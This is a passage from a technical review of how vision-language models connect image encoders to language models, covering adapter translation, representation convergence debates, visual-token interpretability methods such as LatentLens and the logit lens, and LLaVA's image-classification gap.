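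This also casts doubt on the idea that more language is always better. The fine-tuned BEIT and NF-ResNet50 both learned from class labels, but BEIT's came from ImageNet22k, which is much larger and has far more categories. The number of categories an encoder has to distinguish may matter more than whether it learns from sentences. The two encoders also differ in design and in the number of visual tokens, so the comparison is not conclusive. Using a slightly more complex adapter, Krojer and colleagues found a similar gap between DINOv2 and the encoders trained with text.

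Merullo and colleagues also trained probes on the encoders without GPT-J. On everyday photographs, BEIT's vectors separated object categories less well than those of the other two encoders. On CIFAR-100, which consists of tiny, blurry images, BEIT did better than NF-ResNet50. When they trained probes on the same images as the maps, categories that a probe could read from the encoder generally also appeared in the captions. Most of BEIT's wrong names therefore seem to come from weak distinctions in its output rather than from a failure to translate them.

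The map still has to learn which direction in the encoder's output corresponds to which input to GPT-J. Neither the frozen encoder nor the frozen GPT-J could have contained that link, because they were trained separately. GPT-J supplies the words and sometimes adds details that the picture doesn't justify. Merullo and colleagues warn that once GPT-J has written "the beach", it may add "building a sandcastle" because the two often appear together in text.

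### What text teaches about appearance

An untrained GPT-J could not write a caption, so LiMBeR has no equally simple control for what the language model contributes. A text-only model may have learned something about how things look, which would make visual information easier for it to use.

Colour is the clearest example of this shared structure. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models tend to place colour words closer together when people perceive the colours as more similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this result and obtained roughly the same arrangement from images alone, based on which colours tend to appear near each other. A model can thus learn from text how colours relate, for example that orange lies between red and yellow, without processing any images. To recognise orange in a photograph, however, it still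 needs to learn which visual input goes with the word.

Language models also learn something about shape. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which text-only models wrote code that draws pictures. A vision model trained only on these pictures learned reasonably useful features for images.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on different kinds of text to find out where such knowledge comes from. They then connected each model to an image encoder and trained every combination on the same image data. In one experiment, each of 16 models with 3 billion weights learned from a single source, such as code, literature or writing about food. In others, they varied the proportions of text that involves reasoning and text that describes the visible world.

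A small amount of text describing the visible world improved visual performance nearly as much as a large amount. Adding text involving code, mathematics and science continued to improve performance until it made up about 75 percent of the training text. The best of 24 mixtures had 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual text. Models trained on it averaged 32.7 percent across 16 visual tests, compared with 30.7 for the worst. Han and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so small differences between neighbouring mixtures may be noise. They also trained two models at a larger scale, each with 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, or word pieces, of training data. The model whose mixture was chosen partly for vision scored 38.6 percent on the visual tests, compared with 37.3 for the one whose mixture was chosen only for language.

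The visual tests fell into two loose groups. Models that did well at scientific questions about images also tended to do well at counting and judging spatial relations, while models that did well at general questions about a picture's content tended to do well at reading text in images. Scores in one group correlated little with scores in the other. Han and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of prior knowledge, one for reasoning and one for perception, though the correlations within the groups were modest, at 0.33 and 0.37.

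Perception matters more to the question of where visual concepts are stored, and text had a less specific effect on it. A broad crawl of the web was the best single source, and no narrower category of text consistently helped. On 1,861 questions about whether something was present in a picture, the web-trained model had its clearest advantage for small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest that web text mentions a wide range of things, including details that people often overlook.

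Han and colleagues also repeated part of the study with three encoders: MetaCLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone. More reasoning text improved the reasoning scores in nearly the same way with each encoder. The perception scores changed differently with each encoder, and they fell the most when the researchers removed perception examples from the later training on images. This fits the LiMBeR results, in which recognition depended heavily on the encoder.

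The study doesn't isolate what text contributes to a single concept, though. The language models were later trained on about 2 million examples with images, so they could have learned to recognise things then. The study also didn't include the more direct test of leaving mentions of horses out of the training text.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed a more general reason why an image encoder and a language model might fit together. They argue that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from images or from text. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know the world only from shadows on the wall. Phillip Isola, the study's senior researcher, explained in Quanta Magazine that the representations are similar "because they're both shadows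 of the same world" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

One can't directly compare a vector from an image encoder with one from a language model, because their coordinates have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both. The score is the average overlap:

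$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Suppose we take the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a horse in the image encoder, and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If three of the captions belong to those pictures, the overlap for this item is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that the average overlap was higher for language models that predicted text better, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

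They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some training methods give two things similar vectors if they tend to occur close together. In an idealised case, the dot product of the vectors becomes

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The fraction measures how much more likely $x_a$ is when $x_b$ is nearby than in general, and $c$ is a constant. Horses and saddles often appear together in photographs, as do the words "horse" and "saddle" in text. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so the image and text vectors have the same pattern of similarities.

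Real captions don't satisfy that condition. "A horse in a field" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", Huh and colleagues' own example. They accept that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. In a small test, more detailed captions increased agreement between the models.

### What the critics found

Some of the reported agreement came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise when models have wider layers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models give more.

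To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall structure. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

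Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 varied pictures from Wikipedia, only a few may show cars, so two models can agree on the neighbours of a car photograph because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the models can match the photograph to different but sensible neighbours, such as a car photographed from the same angle for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

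When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items but still compared only the ten nearest neighbours, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement was stable when they compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but differ in how they arrange items within them.

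Longer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words on as many as 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached about 100 to 250 words. When they compared the full ordering of images by similarity, this agreement was still only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models. Longer captions would probably have helped more if the short ones had merely left out necessary details.

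They also found that the link between capability and agreement with image encoders had weakened. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent language models did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions are partly responsible. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the noise in captions seems to matter more than their length.

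With good captions, agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. This result counters the claim that the trend has ended, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the shared structure is coarse, because Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports a finer match, reporting that the meaning shared by vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make.

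Alexei Efros, who worked on the study with Koepke, advised three of the four people who proposed the original hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong and that the differences between models are more informative than the similarities. Isola prefers to look for similarities because he considers them more useful for explaining the models.

A coarse match could be enough to make an image encoder and a language model easier to join. A coarse match would also fit the results with BEIT, where GPT-J often named a similar animal instead of the right one. But the neighbour scores don't measure how well an adapter can translate between two models. CLIP's training matches images with captions directly, but in Herbst and colleagues' tests its own image and text encoders scored lower than DINOv2 paired with a separately trained language model. Merullo and colleagues found almost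 no correlation between how GPT-J and the image encoders arranged ten kinds of animal, even though LiMBeR's captions worked.

This is possible because a trained map can amplify a few useful directions and suppress the rest, whereas a comparison of neighbours uses the vectors as they are. For example, an encoder could distinguish horses perfectly along one direction while most of its other directions encode the background. So LiMBeR's success is good evidence that the encoder's output contains usable distinctions, but weaker evidence that the two models had organised their concepts in the same way. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, that also found models behaving alike despite having different internal representations. A third, by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, found that how much separately trained models agree depends on how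 much information their two kinds of data share.

### Using visual knowledge to answer written questions

Joining a language model to an encoder could also change how the language model processes text. If training on pictures gave the backbone a visual concept it could use for any kind of input, the model should improve at written problems that are easier to solve by picturing them. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A Failure of Imagination*.

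Singh and colleagues compared two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models they were built from. The researchers wrote programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. A model had to count the shapes of each kind, either from the finished picture or from the code alone, which lists the coordinates of each line. The picture makes the task much easier.

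The vision-language models did no better than the text-only models when given the code. Both did far worse than the vision-language models did when given the picture. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate this gap. LLaVA scored only 6 percent even with the picture, so Singh and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

They then used probes to check whether the vision-language models represented the shapes better internally but failed to use that information. One set of probes predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the model's activations as it processed the code. Another tested how well those activations could be matched to DINOv2's vectors for the finished pictures. Both worked better on trained models than on copies with random weights, so the models had learned something about the shapes from text alone. But the extra training on images had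 generally added nothing the probes could detect.

The missing ability can be trained. Singh and colleagues made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and gave one the picture and the other the code. They trained the copy with the code to reproduce the internal activations of the copy with the picture. The training prompts did not mention counting. The trained copy became better at counting shapes from code, even in drawings with up to eight shapes, although its training had included no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples.

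The results make it risky to test a backbone's visual knowledge with written questions alone, because its weights may support an answer when visual tokens are present but not when the same information is given as text. Counting shapes from coordinates is a narrow task, though, and a model that fails at it could still use what it learned from photographs to answer a written question about a horse's mane.

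## Whether the adapter's output can be read as language

If the adapter translates pictures into words, those words should be detectable in the visual tokens before the language backbone processes them. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for them in the version of LiMBeR that connects the image-only encoder BEIT to GPT-J. They compared each visual token with the input vector of every entry in GPT-J's vocabulary and listed the five entries whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction. As a control, they did the same with random vectors.

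For a photograph of a snowboarder, one visual token gave "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets", and another gave "oily", "stant", "cement", "Caribbean" and "Nad". A random vector gave "Movement", "Ord", "CLUD", "levy" and "LI". CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits an image, averaged 19.17 for the lists from visual tokens and 19.22 for the random lists over 1,000 photographs. Nouns from people's own descriptions scored 27.89, so CLIPScore is higher here for words that fit the image.

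The researchers also compared the full distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The share of lists scoring below any given value never differed by more than 3.7 percentage points between visual tokens and random vectors (D = 0.037). For the human nouns, D was above 0.9. But GPT-J still wrote captions that fitted the pictures, with an average score of 23.62. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image to language happens deeper inside GPT-J.

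This is a clear negative result, but it covers only one way of reading visual tokens in one model. A word's input vector is what GPT-J receives before its first layer. The adapter was optimized only for good captions, so visual tokens did not have to resemble these vectors. The tokens could carry the same information in a form that GPT-J normally uses several layers later.

### Three ways to read a visual token

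Krojer and colleagues point out that the usual reading methods follow the same steps. Each takes the vector $h$ at a visual token's position in some layer, scores it against a set of labeled reference vectors, and returns the highest-scoring labels. The methods differ in their reference vectors.

The method that Schwettmann and colleagues used takes the vectors with which words enter the backbone. If $e_j$ is the input vector of vocabulary entry $j$, the score is the cosine similarity

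$$s_j = \cos(h, e_j) = \frac{h \cdot e_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

The logit lens takes the columns $u_j$ of the unembedding matrix as its reference vectors:

$$s_j = u_j \cdot h$$

The logit lens's highest-scoring entry is the word the model would output next if $h$ were its final state, which may not describe what $h$ contains. When Krojer and colleagues tested images of printed text, the logit lens returned "potato" or the ending "es" for the word "couch".

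Their own method, LatentLens, compares the visual token with the backbone's states for words in whole sentences:

$$s_{j,t,m} = \cos\left(h^{\ell}, r_{j,t}^{m}\right)$$

In this formula, $r_{j,t}^{m}$ is the state at word $t$ of sentence $j$ after layer $m$ of the backbone. The layers $m$ and $\ell$ can differ, so a visual token that has just entered the backbone may resemble text that the backbone has already processed through ten layers. For the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch".

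Comparing patch vectors with words in context makes sense because a patch vector can already contain context from the rest of the picture when it reaches the backbone. A word's input vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" has the same one in "river bank" and "bank loan", and only the backbone's layers add the context.

### What the logit lens finds in the later layers

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens in 170 photographs with large objects. At the layer where the method worked best for each photograph, 23.7 percent of the visual tokens on the object decoded to its correct name. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of correct tokens was only 6.5 percent, again in a late layer.

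Some readings were more specific than the object's name. Tokens on a patterned sweater gave "cross" and "diam", probably the start of "diamond". This is surprising because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at the position of a visual token. Veikherman and colleagues show a similar example, where tokens on a plate give no meaningful words in the early layers but give "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

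These results fit the view that the backbone translates visual information into language, but the method favours late layers by design, because its reference vectors belong to the model's output. Even in late layers, it can miss information. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that image patches in layers 26 to 28 gave mostly punctuation and small words such as "a" and "in". Removing a direction associated with text in general made the same patches give "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

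A word can also appear at a position without coming from the image patch there. Neo and colleagues found numbers at background tokens in a picture of apples, possibly a count of the apples. When they replaced those tokens with an average token, the numbers still appeared and the model's description of the picture did not change. They suspect the backbone produced the numbers.

### Comparing visual tokens with words in sentences

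Krojer and colleagues tested all three methods on the nine models they had trained with frozen encoders and backbones, and on six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. For LatentLens, they ran nearly 3 million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and kept up to 20 states for every vocabulary entry at each of eight layers. A patch showing a church tower might then match the state for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

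Deciding whether "clocks" suits a patch of church tower is hard to automate, so the researchers used GPT-5 as a judge. They gave it the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five best words from one method. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. Its verdict matched the researchers' majority label in 84.4 percent of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68.

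LatentLens made an average of 68 percent of visual tokens interpretable across the 15 models and all the layers tested, compared with 32 percent for the nearest input vectors and 24 percent for the logit lens. The logit lens made less than 25 percent of tokens interpretable in the early layers of all nine specially trained models. LatentLens made between about 60 and 85 percent interpretable at almost every layer, including the input.

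The judge's standard is lenient, though. It still counted about 38 percent of visual tokens as interpretable in a control model trained only to answer whether an object was in the top or bottom half of a picture, mostly because of generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Such words could account for some of the 68 percent. In the caption-trained models, however, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the matching words named something visible inside the box.

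In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter test and found a much lower rate. They counted a visual token on an object as a success only if the object's exact label was among the token's five nearest input vectors. About 2 percent of such tokens passed at the input, rising to about 10 percent after layer 7. The test is also too harsh because it requires every token inside a rectangle labelled "horse" to match "horse". A token on the horse's saddle would fail if it matched "saddle", and a token on the grass between the horse's legs would fail if it matched "grass".

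The choice of language model also matters a lot. Even with the nearest input vectors, Krojer and colleagues could interpret 34 to 62 percent of visual tokens in the models built on OLMo, but less than 20 percent in those built on Qwen2. The 2023 result for GPT-J therefore doesn't hold for language models in general. BEIT's lack of training on text probably doesn't fully explain that result, since visual tokens from DINOv2, which also learned from images alone, were about as interpretable as those from CLIP. Krojer and colleagues did not test GPT-J, so LatentLens might find suitable words in that model where Schwettmann and colleagues found none.

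Interpretable visual tokens don't guarantee good answers. The models that used DINOv2 had interpretable tokens but wrote the worst captions. A token can match a sensible word, such as "animal", and still lack the details needed for an accurate description.

### Visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens also records which layer the best-matching text comes from. For OLMo with SigLIP, most nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. For Qwen2 with SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were in. Across the models, visual tokens at the input mostly resembled text from about layers 8 to 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap".

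A second measurement suggests why. In the models with frozen backbones, visual tokens changed little in the early layers. Their cosine similarity to their input state often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle of the network, while for words it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The early layers seem to combine each word with its context, and the encoder has already done something similar for image patches.

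This is truer of some models than others. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the backbone on images, the visual tokens entering the backbone were closest to text representations from layer 4. Their similarity to their input state eventually fell to 0.10, so this backbone changes them considerably.

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added a correction for three of the existing models, in which the share of interpretable tokens dropped sharply at some layers. A few text states had become the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. To remove these "hub neighbours", the researchers standardised every coordinate $d$ of the vectors:

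$$z_d = \frac{h_d - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

They calculated the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ separately for visual tokens and text. With this change, roughly 50 to 80 percent of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer of the three models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, had previously averaged 33 to 35 percent. The overall figure of 68 percent seems to include the uncorrected results, so it is probably a little low.

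### Does the model use what the lens finds?

Krojer and colleagues report no test of whether the words LatentLens finds affect the model's answers. They tried deleting either interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to report. They expect pushing a visual token towards different neighbours would often change the caption. Without such an experiment, LatentLens provides evidence that concepts are present in the visual tokens, but not that the model uses them in this form.

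Fan and colleagues did intervene in the model, although they selected tokens in groups and not by the words the tokens matched. In LLaVA-1.5, they found that about 40 percent of the visual tokens entering the backbone were nearly the same for every picture. Most of these, about 30 percent of all visual tokens, lay far from the word vectors and received little attention from the text. Removing them raised the average score on a set of tests from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number at random from the remaining visual tokens lowered it to 50.1. So the visual tokens closer to the word vectors, as a group, contribute more to the answers.

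They also retrained the model with the visual tokens entering the backbone at a later layer. The average score was 53.3 with entry at layer 5, slightly better than the original model, and 51.3 with entry at layer 10. One would expect this if the adapter's output already resembles the backbone's representations of text at later layers.

The length of the vectors could be part of the mechanism. When a layer adds an update of a given size to the residual stream, it changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Visual tokens are much longer than word vectors, so the early layers may barely change their direction. When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them in much the same way as they change words, but the model also became worse at understanding images.

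In another experiment, they retrained the model with parts of the backbone switched off at the positions of visual tokens. Text tokens could still attend to those positions. Without the feed-forward blocks, the score on general questions about pictures fell only from 58.7 to 57.8. Without attention between visual tokens, it didn't fall at all. But on tests of finding a described object in the picture, switching off this attention reduced the score from 54.0 to 37.2. For many general questions, then, the backbone's text positions can use something close to the adapter's raw output, but locating an object seems to require comparing patches inside the backbone.

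The researchers retrained the model each time, so the remaining parts could have learned to compensate. The original LLaVA-1.5 may therefore rely on parts that a retrained model can do without.

### Evidence for a late match

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about where visual tokens begin to resemble language. They used a linear adapter to connect a frozen CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. The combined model performed about as well as the original LLaVA on several tests, so the adapter had learned to give the language model usable information.

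Instead of looking for similar words, they used sparse autoencoders that others had trained on Gemma's activations for text, with a separate one for each layer. If visual tokens in some layer resemble ordinary text states, the text autoencoder for that layer should be able to rebuild them accurately from a small number of features. For $N$ visual tokens $v_i$ in layer $\ell$, the two measures are

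$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert v_i^\ell - \hat{v}_i^\ell\right\rVert^2, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i^\ell}{D}$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, $n_i$ is the number of features it used, and $D$ is the number of features available. The researchers calculated both measures for 5,000 examples and compared the results with those from a text-only version in which a written answer replaced the picture.

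For a test on another 1,000 examples, they first excluded features that were active for many pictures or much of the text, since these carry little information about a particular image. They then took the three strongest remaining features among the visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any feature's written description strongly matched something in the picture.

By about layer 18, the error and the number of active features had fallen, and matches between feature descriptions and pictures had risen steeply. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual tokens are poorly aligned with the backbone's early layers and only gradually come to use its language features.

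### How both results can hold

LatentLens finds the text state closest to a visual token, and one is always closest, however far away it is. An autoencoder, by contrast, has to rebuild the whole vector. In several of the models that Krojer and colleagues examined, cosine similarities between visual tokens and their nearest neighbours at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, which is 16 percent at a similarity of 0.4 and 4 percent at 0.2. A neighbour can therefore describe the patch correctly even when most of the visual token's squared length lies in other directions.

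It helps to split each visual token into two parts:

$$h = c + s$$

where $c$ is common to all visual tokens and $s$ depends on the patch. The dot product with a text state $r$ is then $c \cdot r + s \cdot r$. If $c \cdot r$ is about the same for "horse", "cow" and every other word, the order of the words depends only on $s$, even if $s$ is small. The nearest neighbour is then meaningful. But the autoencoder also has to reconstruct $c$, which may be unlike anything in its training text, so its error is large.

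If $c \cdot r$ is much higher for a few text states than for the rest, those states will rank first for nearly every picture, which would explain the hub neighbours. The correction removes $c$ by subtracting the mean. The punctuation marks in *When Language Overwrites Vision* could have a similar cause, since removing a shared direction also made them disappear.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) first removed the part common to each kind of representation. They subtracted the average state of 100 other words from each word's state in Gemma 3 4B, and the average for a plain grey image from each visual token. Then, starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until its visual tokens, at a chosen layer, pointed in the same direction as the state for a word such as "Jupiter". Finally, they asked GPT-5 what the image showed,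 telling it only the category.

Even at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70 percent of the seasons. The result for animals is more impressive, because a random guess would be right for one season in four. Without being given the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. The method failed for famous people at every layer. Such failures are hard to interpret, because the search may not have found a suitable image even if the word and the picture match inside the model.

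The method also has the opposite weakness, because it finds images designed to match a word, and ordinary photographs might not match it as well. Wybitul and colleagues therefore compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. Outside Gemma's middle layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, both words were closer to random noise than to either set of photographs. This didn't happen in a second model, InternVL3. So even with real photographs, visual tokens in the early layers point towards the right word once the common part is removed.

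Another difference is that LatentLens can match visual tokens at the input with text from layer 12, whereas the autoencoder study by Venhoff and colleagues always compared visual tokens with text from the same layer. If the adapter's output resembles text from the middle of the network, an autoencoder trained on text from layer 2 should fit it badly. The fit would improve as the visual tokens reached layers whose text they already resembled, which probably explains some of the delay until layer 18. Applying the autoencoders from Gemma's middle layers to the visual tokens at its input would test this.

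Differences in vector length may also have exaggerated the early mismatch. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text states in their models. The error $E_\ell$ isn't adjusted for length, so if Gemma-2's visual tokens are similarly long, the error would be high even for a reconstruction that points in nearly the right direction. But length can't easily explain why the feature descriptions matched the pictures only in later layers, so that result is better evidence that something in the visual tokens becomes more like text as the backbone processes them.

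### How the prompt changes visual tokens

In LLaVA-1.5, the picture comes before the question, but some models accept text before the picture. The backbone can then use that text when it processes the visual tokens, although the adapter's output stays the same.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Most of their pictures contained two or three coloured shapes. A question such as "What shape is left of the green circle?" came before the picture. They trained probes on the visual tokens of each shape to predict whether the question was about that shape.

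The probes performed at about chance in the early layers and best in the middle to late layers. When the text before the picture was empty or only described the shapes, the probes stayed at chance in every layer. The adapter has no access to the question, so the backbone must have added the information to the visual tokens.

Song and colleagues then checked whether the model uses this marking. They calculated the average difference between a shape's visual tokens when the question was about it and when it wasn't. Adding this difference to a shape's tokens should make the model treat the shape as relevant, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. In a picture with one green shape, for example, adding it to the tokens of a blue cross could make the model count two green shapes. These changes worked in about 60 percent of counting questions and in nearly all questions about whether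 a shape was present or where it was. Random vectors of the same length worked less well. The differences calculated from coloured shapes also worked on a set of 100 photographs.

The prompt can also affect how strongly the visual tokens represent an object's properties. Instructions to focus on shape or colour strengthened the directions for that property. When the question was about position, the relevant object's shape and colour became more pronounced in the late layers. When Song and colleagues froze that object's visual tokens partway through the backbone, the model's preference for the correct colour or shape over the other object's weakened, even if they froze the tokens only in the last few layers.

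The experiments used mostly simple pictures, and the models' visual tokens already contained the relevant colours and shapes without any prompt. The prompt changed which object and which properties stood out. This effect also matters when interpreting the studies in which visual tokens hardly changed, because Krojer and colleagues placed the picture before the text, so the backbone had no question to adapt the tokens to.

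### What "translation by the adapter" can still mean

The evidence is against the strongest form of the idea that the adapter translates images into language, in which it would turn a picture of a horse into the backbone's input vector for "horse". GPT-J's visual tokens were no closer to suitable words than random vectors were, and exact labels were rare at the input even in newer models.

A weaker claim has much better support. The adapter seems to map patch vectors so that the part specific to each patch points in directions the backbone also uses for related words, often when it is several layers into processing a text. The backbone can then apply some of what it learned from text without first converting the visual tokens into words.

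Krojer and colleagues' training experiments also provide evidence about where this correspondence is stored. They kept CLIP and OLMo frozen while training the adapter, and measured at several points what share of the visual tokens they could interpret with LatentLens. After 100 steps, the share was about 12 percent, which the researchers consider close to chance. After 1,000 steps, it was 67 percent in the first layers but 17 percent in the deeper ones, and after 6,000 steps it was about 75 percent in both. Only the adapter's weights had changed, so they must store the link between CLIP's directions and OLMo's text states.

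However, the adapter's weights don't need to store much about what horses look like. When the researchers replaced its three layers with a single linear map, which can only rearrange the distinctions the encoder has made, the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

The link between the encoder and the backbone also depends on how the adapter is trained. The adapter trained to answer only "top" or "bottom" shared no nearest neighbours with the caption-trained one. Even two adapters trained on the same captions from different random starting points shared only about half of their five nearest neighbours, though the words were still similar in meaning. Caption training thus teaches the adapter one of several workable ways to connect the same visual distinctions to the same language model.

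## Concepts the encoder distinguishes but the answer misses, and what training the adapter repairs

If the adapter learns from captions how CLIP's directions correspond to the backbone's, it could learn this poorly for things the captions rarely name, even when the encoder distinguishes them well. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between what LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder distinguishes and what the model answers correctly.

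Researchers showed LLaVA 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, asked what type of object was in each, and accepted any answer that included the correct class name. LLaVA was right 22.8 percent of the time. Its vision encoder, CLIP, was right 74.8 percent of the time when the researchers used it with CLIP's text encoder to pick the closest of the 1,000 class names.

The way of asking accounts for some of the difference. CLIP chooses from a list, while LLaVA can answer "dog" for a husky, which is true but doesn't count. Accepting synonyms only raised its accuracy to 24.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that LLaVA would give each class name as its answer, and took the most probable one. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, this was right 35.3 percent of the time. Some names are probable whatever the picture shows, so they also tried a score that corrects for this:

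$$s(c) = t\,P(c \mid \text{image, question}) + (1-t)\,P(c \mid \text{question})$$

When $t$ is above 1, the second term lowers the score of names that would be likely without the picture. This method did best of those tested, reaching 47.6 percent.

When the prompt listed only two class names, LLaVA chose the right one 94.3 percent of the time and CLIP 99.8 percent. With 100 names, LLaVA's accuracy fell to 46.6 percent, but CLIP's fell only to 92.7 percent.

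LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so it must relearn during its own training which directions in the image features correspond to which names.

### The information reaches the last layer

The backbone might lose the details that distinguish the classes while processing the visual tokens. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of LLaVA's last layer. The probe identified the correct ImageNet class 77.1 percent of the time using the average activation over all positions, and 76.9 percent of the time using only the last position, where the model begins its answer.

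The probe learned from ImageNet's labelled training photographs and CLIP's text encoder did not, so this result doesn't show that the backbone improves on CLIP's 74.8 percent. A fairer comparison is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's output with the same labels, which reached 85.2 percent. The probe on LLaVA's last layer scored about eight points lower, so some information is missing or harder to read there, but this gap is small compared with what the answers miss.

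The contrast is even greater for flowers. LLaVA correctly named the flower, out of 102 kinds, in 5.9 percent of photographs, but a probe on the last position identified it in 94.5 percent. Probes on single visual token positions reached 17 to 26 percent. The backbone had evidently combined evidence from many patches at the last position, where it begins the answer, yet it usually failed to name the flower. However, a probe learns which name goes with which flower during its own training, so its success shows only that the model distinguishes the flowers.

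LLaVA may fail to name some classes because their names rarely appear in its training data. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name appears there. LLaVA was right on 82.7 percent of photographs from classes with more than 10,000 mentions, and on 3.0 percent of those from classes with fewer than ten. The rank correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.76.

Names that are common in LLaVA's training data are probably also common in Vicuna's training text, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the image training is responsible. But CLIP separated the rarely mentioned classes about as well as the common ones, with a correlation of -0.13 between its accuracy and these counts.

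### Training only the adapter

Zhang and colleagues then kept the encoder and backbone frozen and trained the adapter for one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Each example paired a photograph and the question with the class name as the answer. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 22.8 to 85.7 percent, about the same as that of the linear classifier on CLIP's output.

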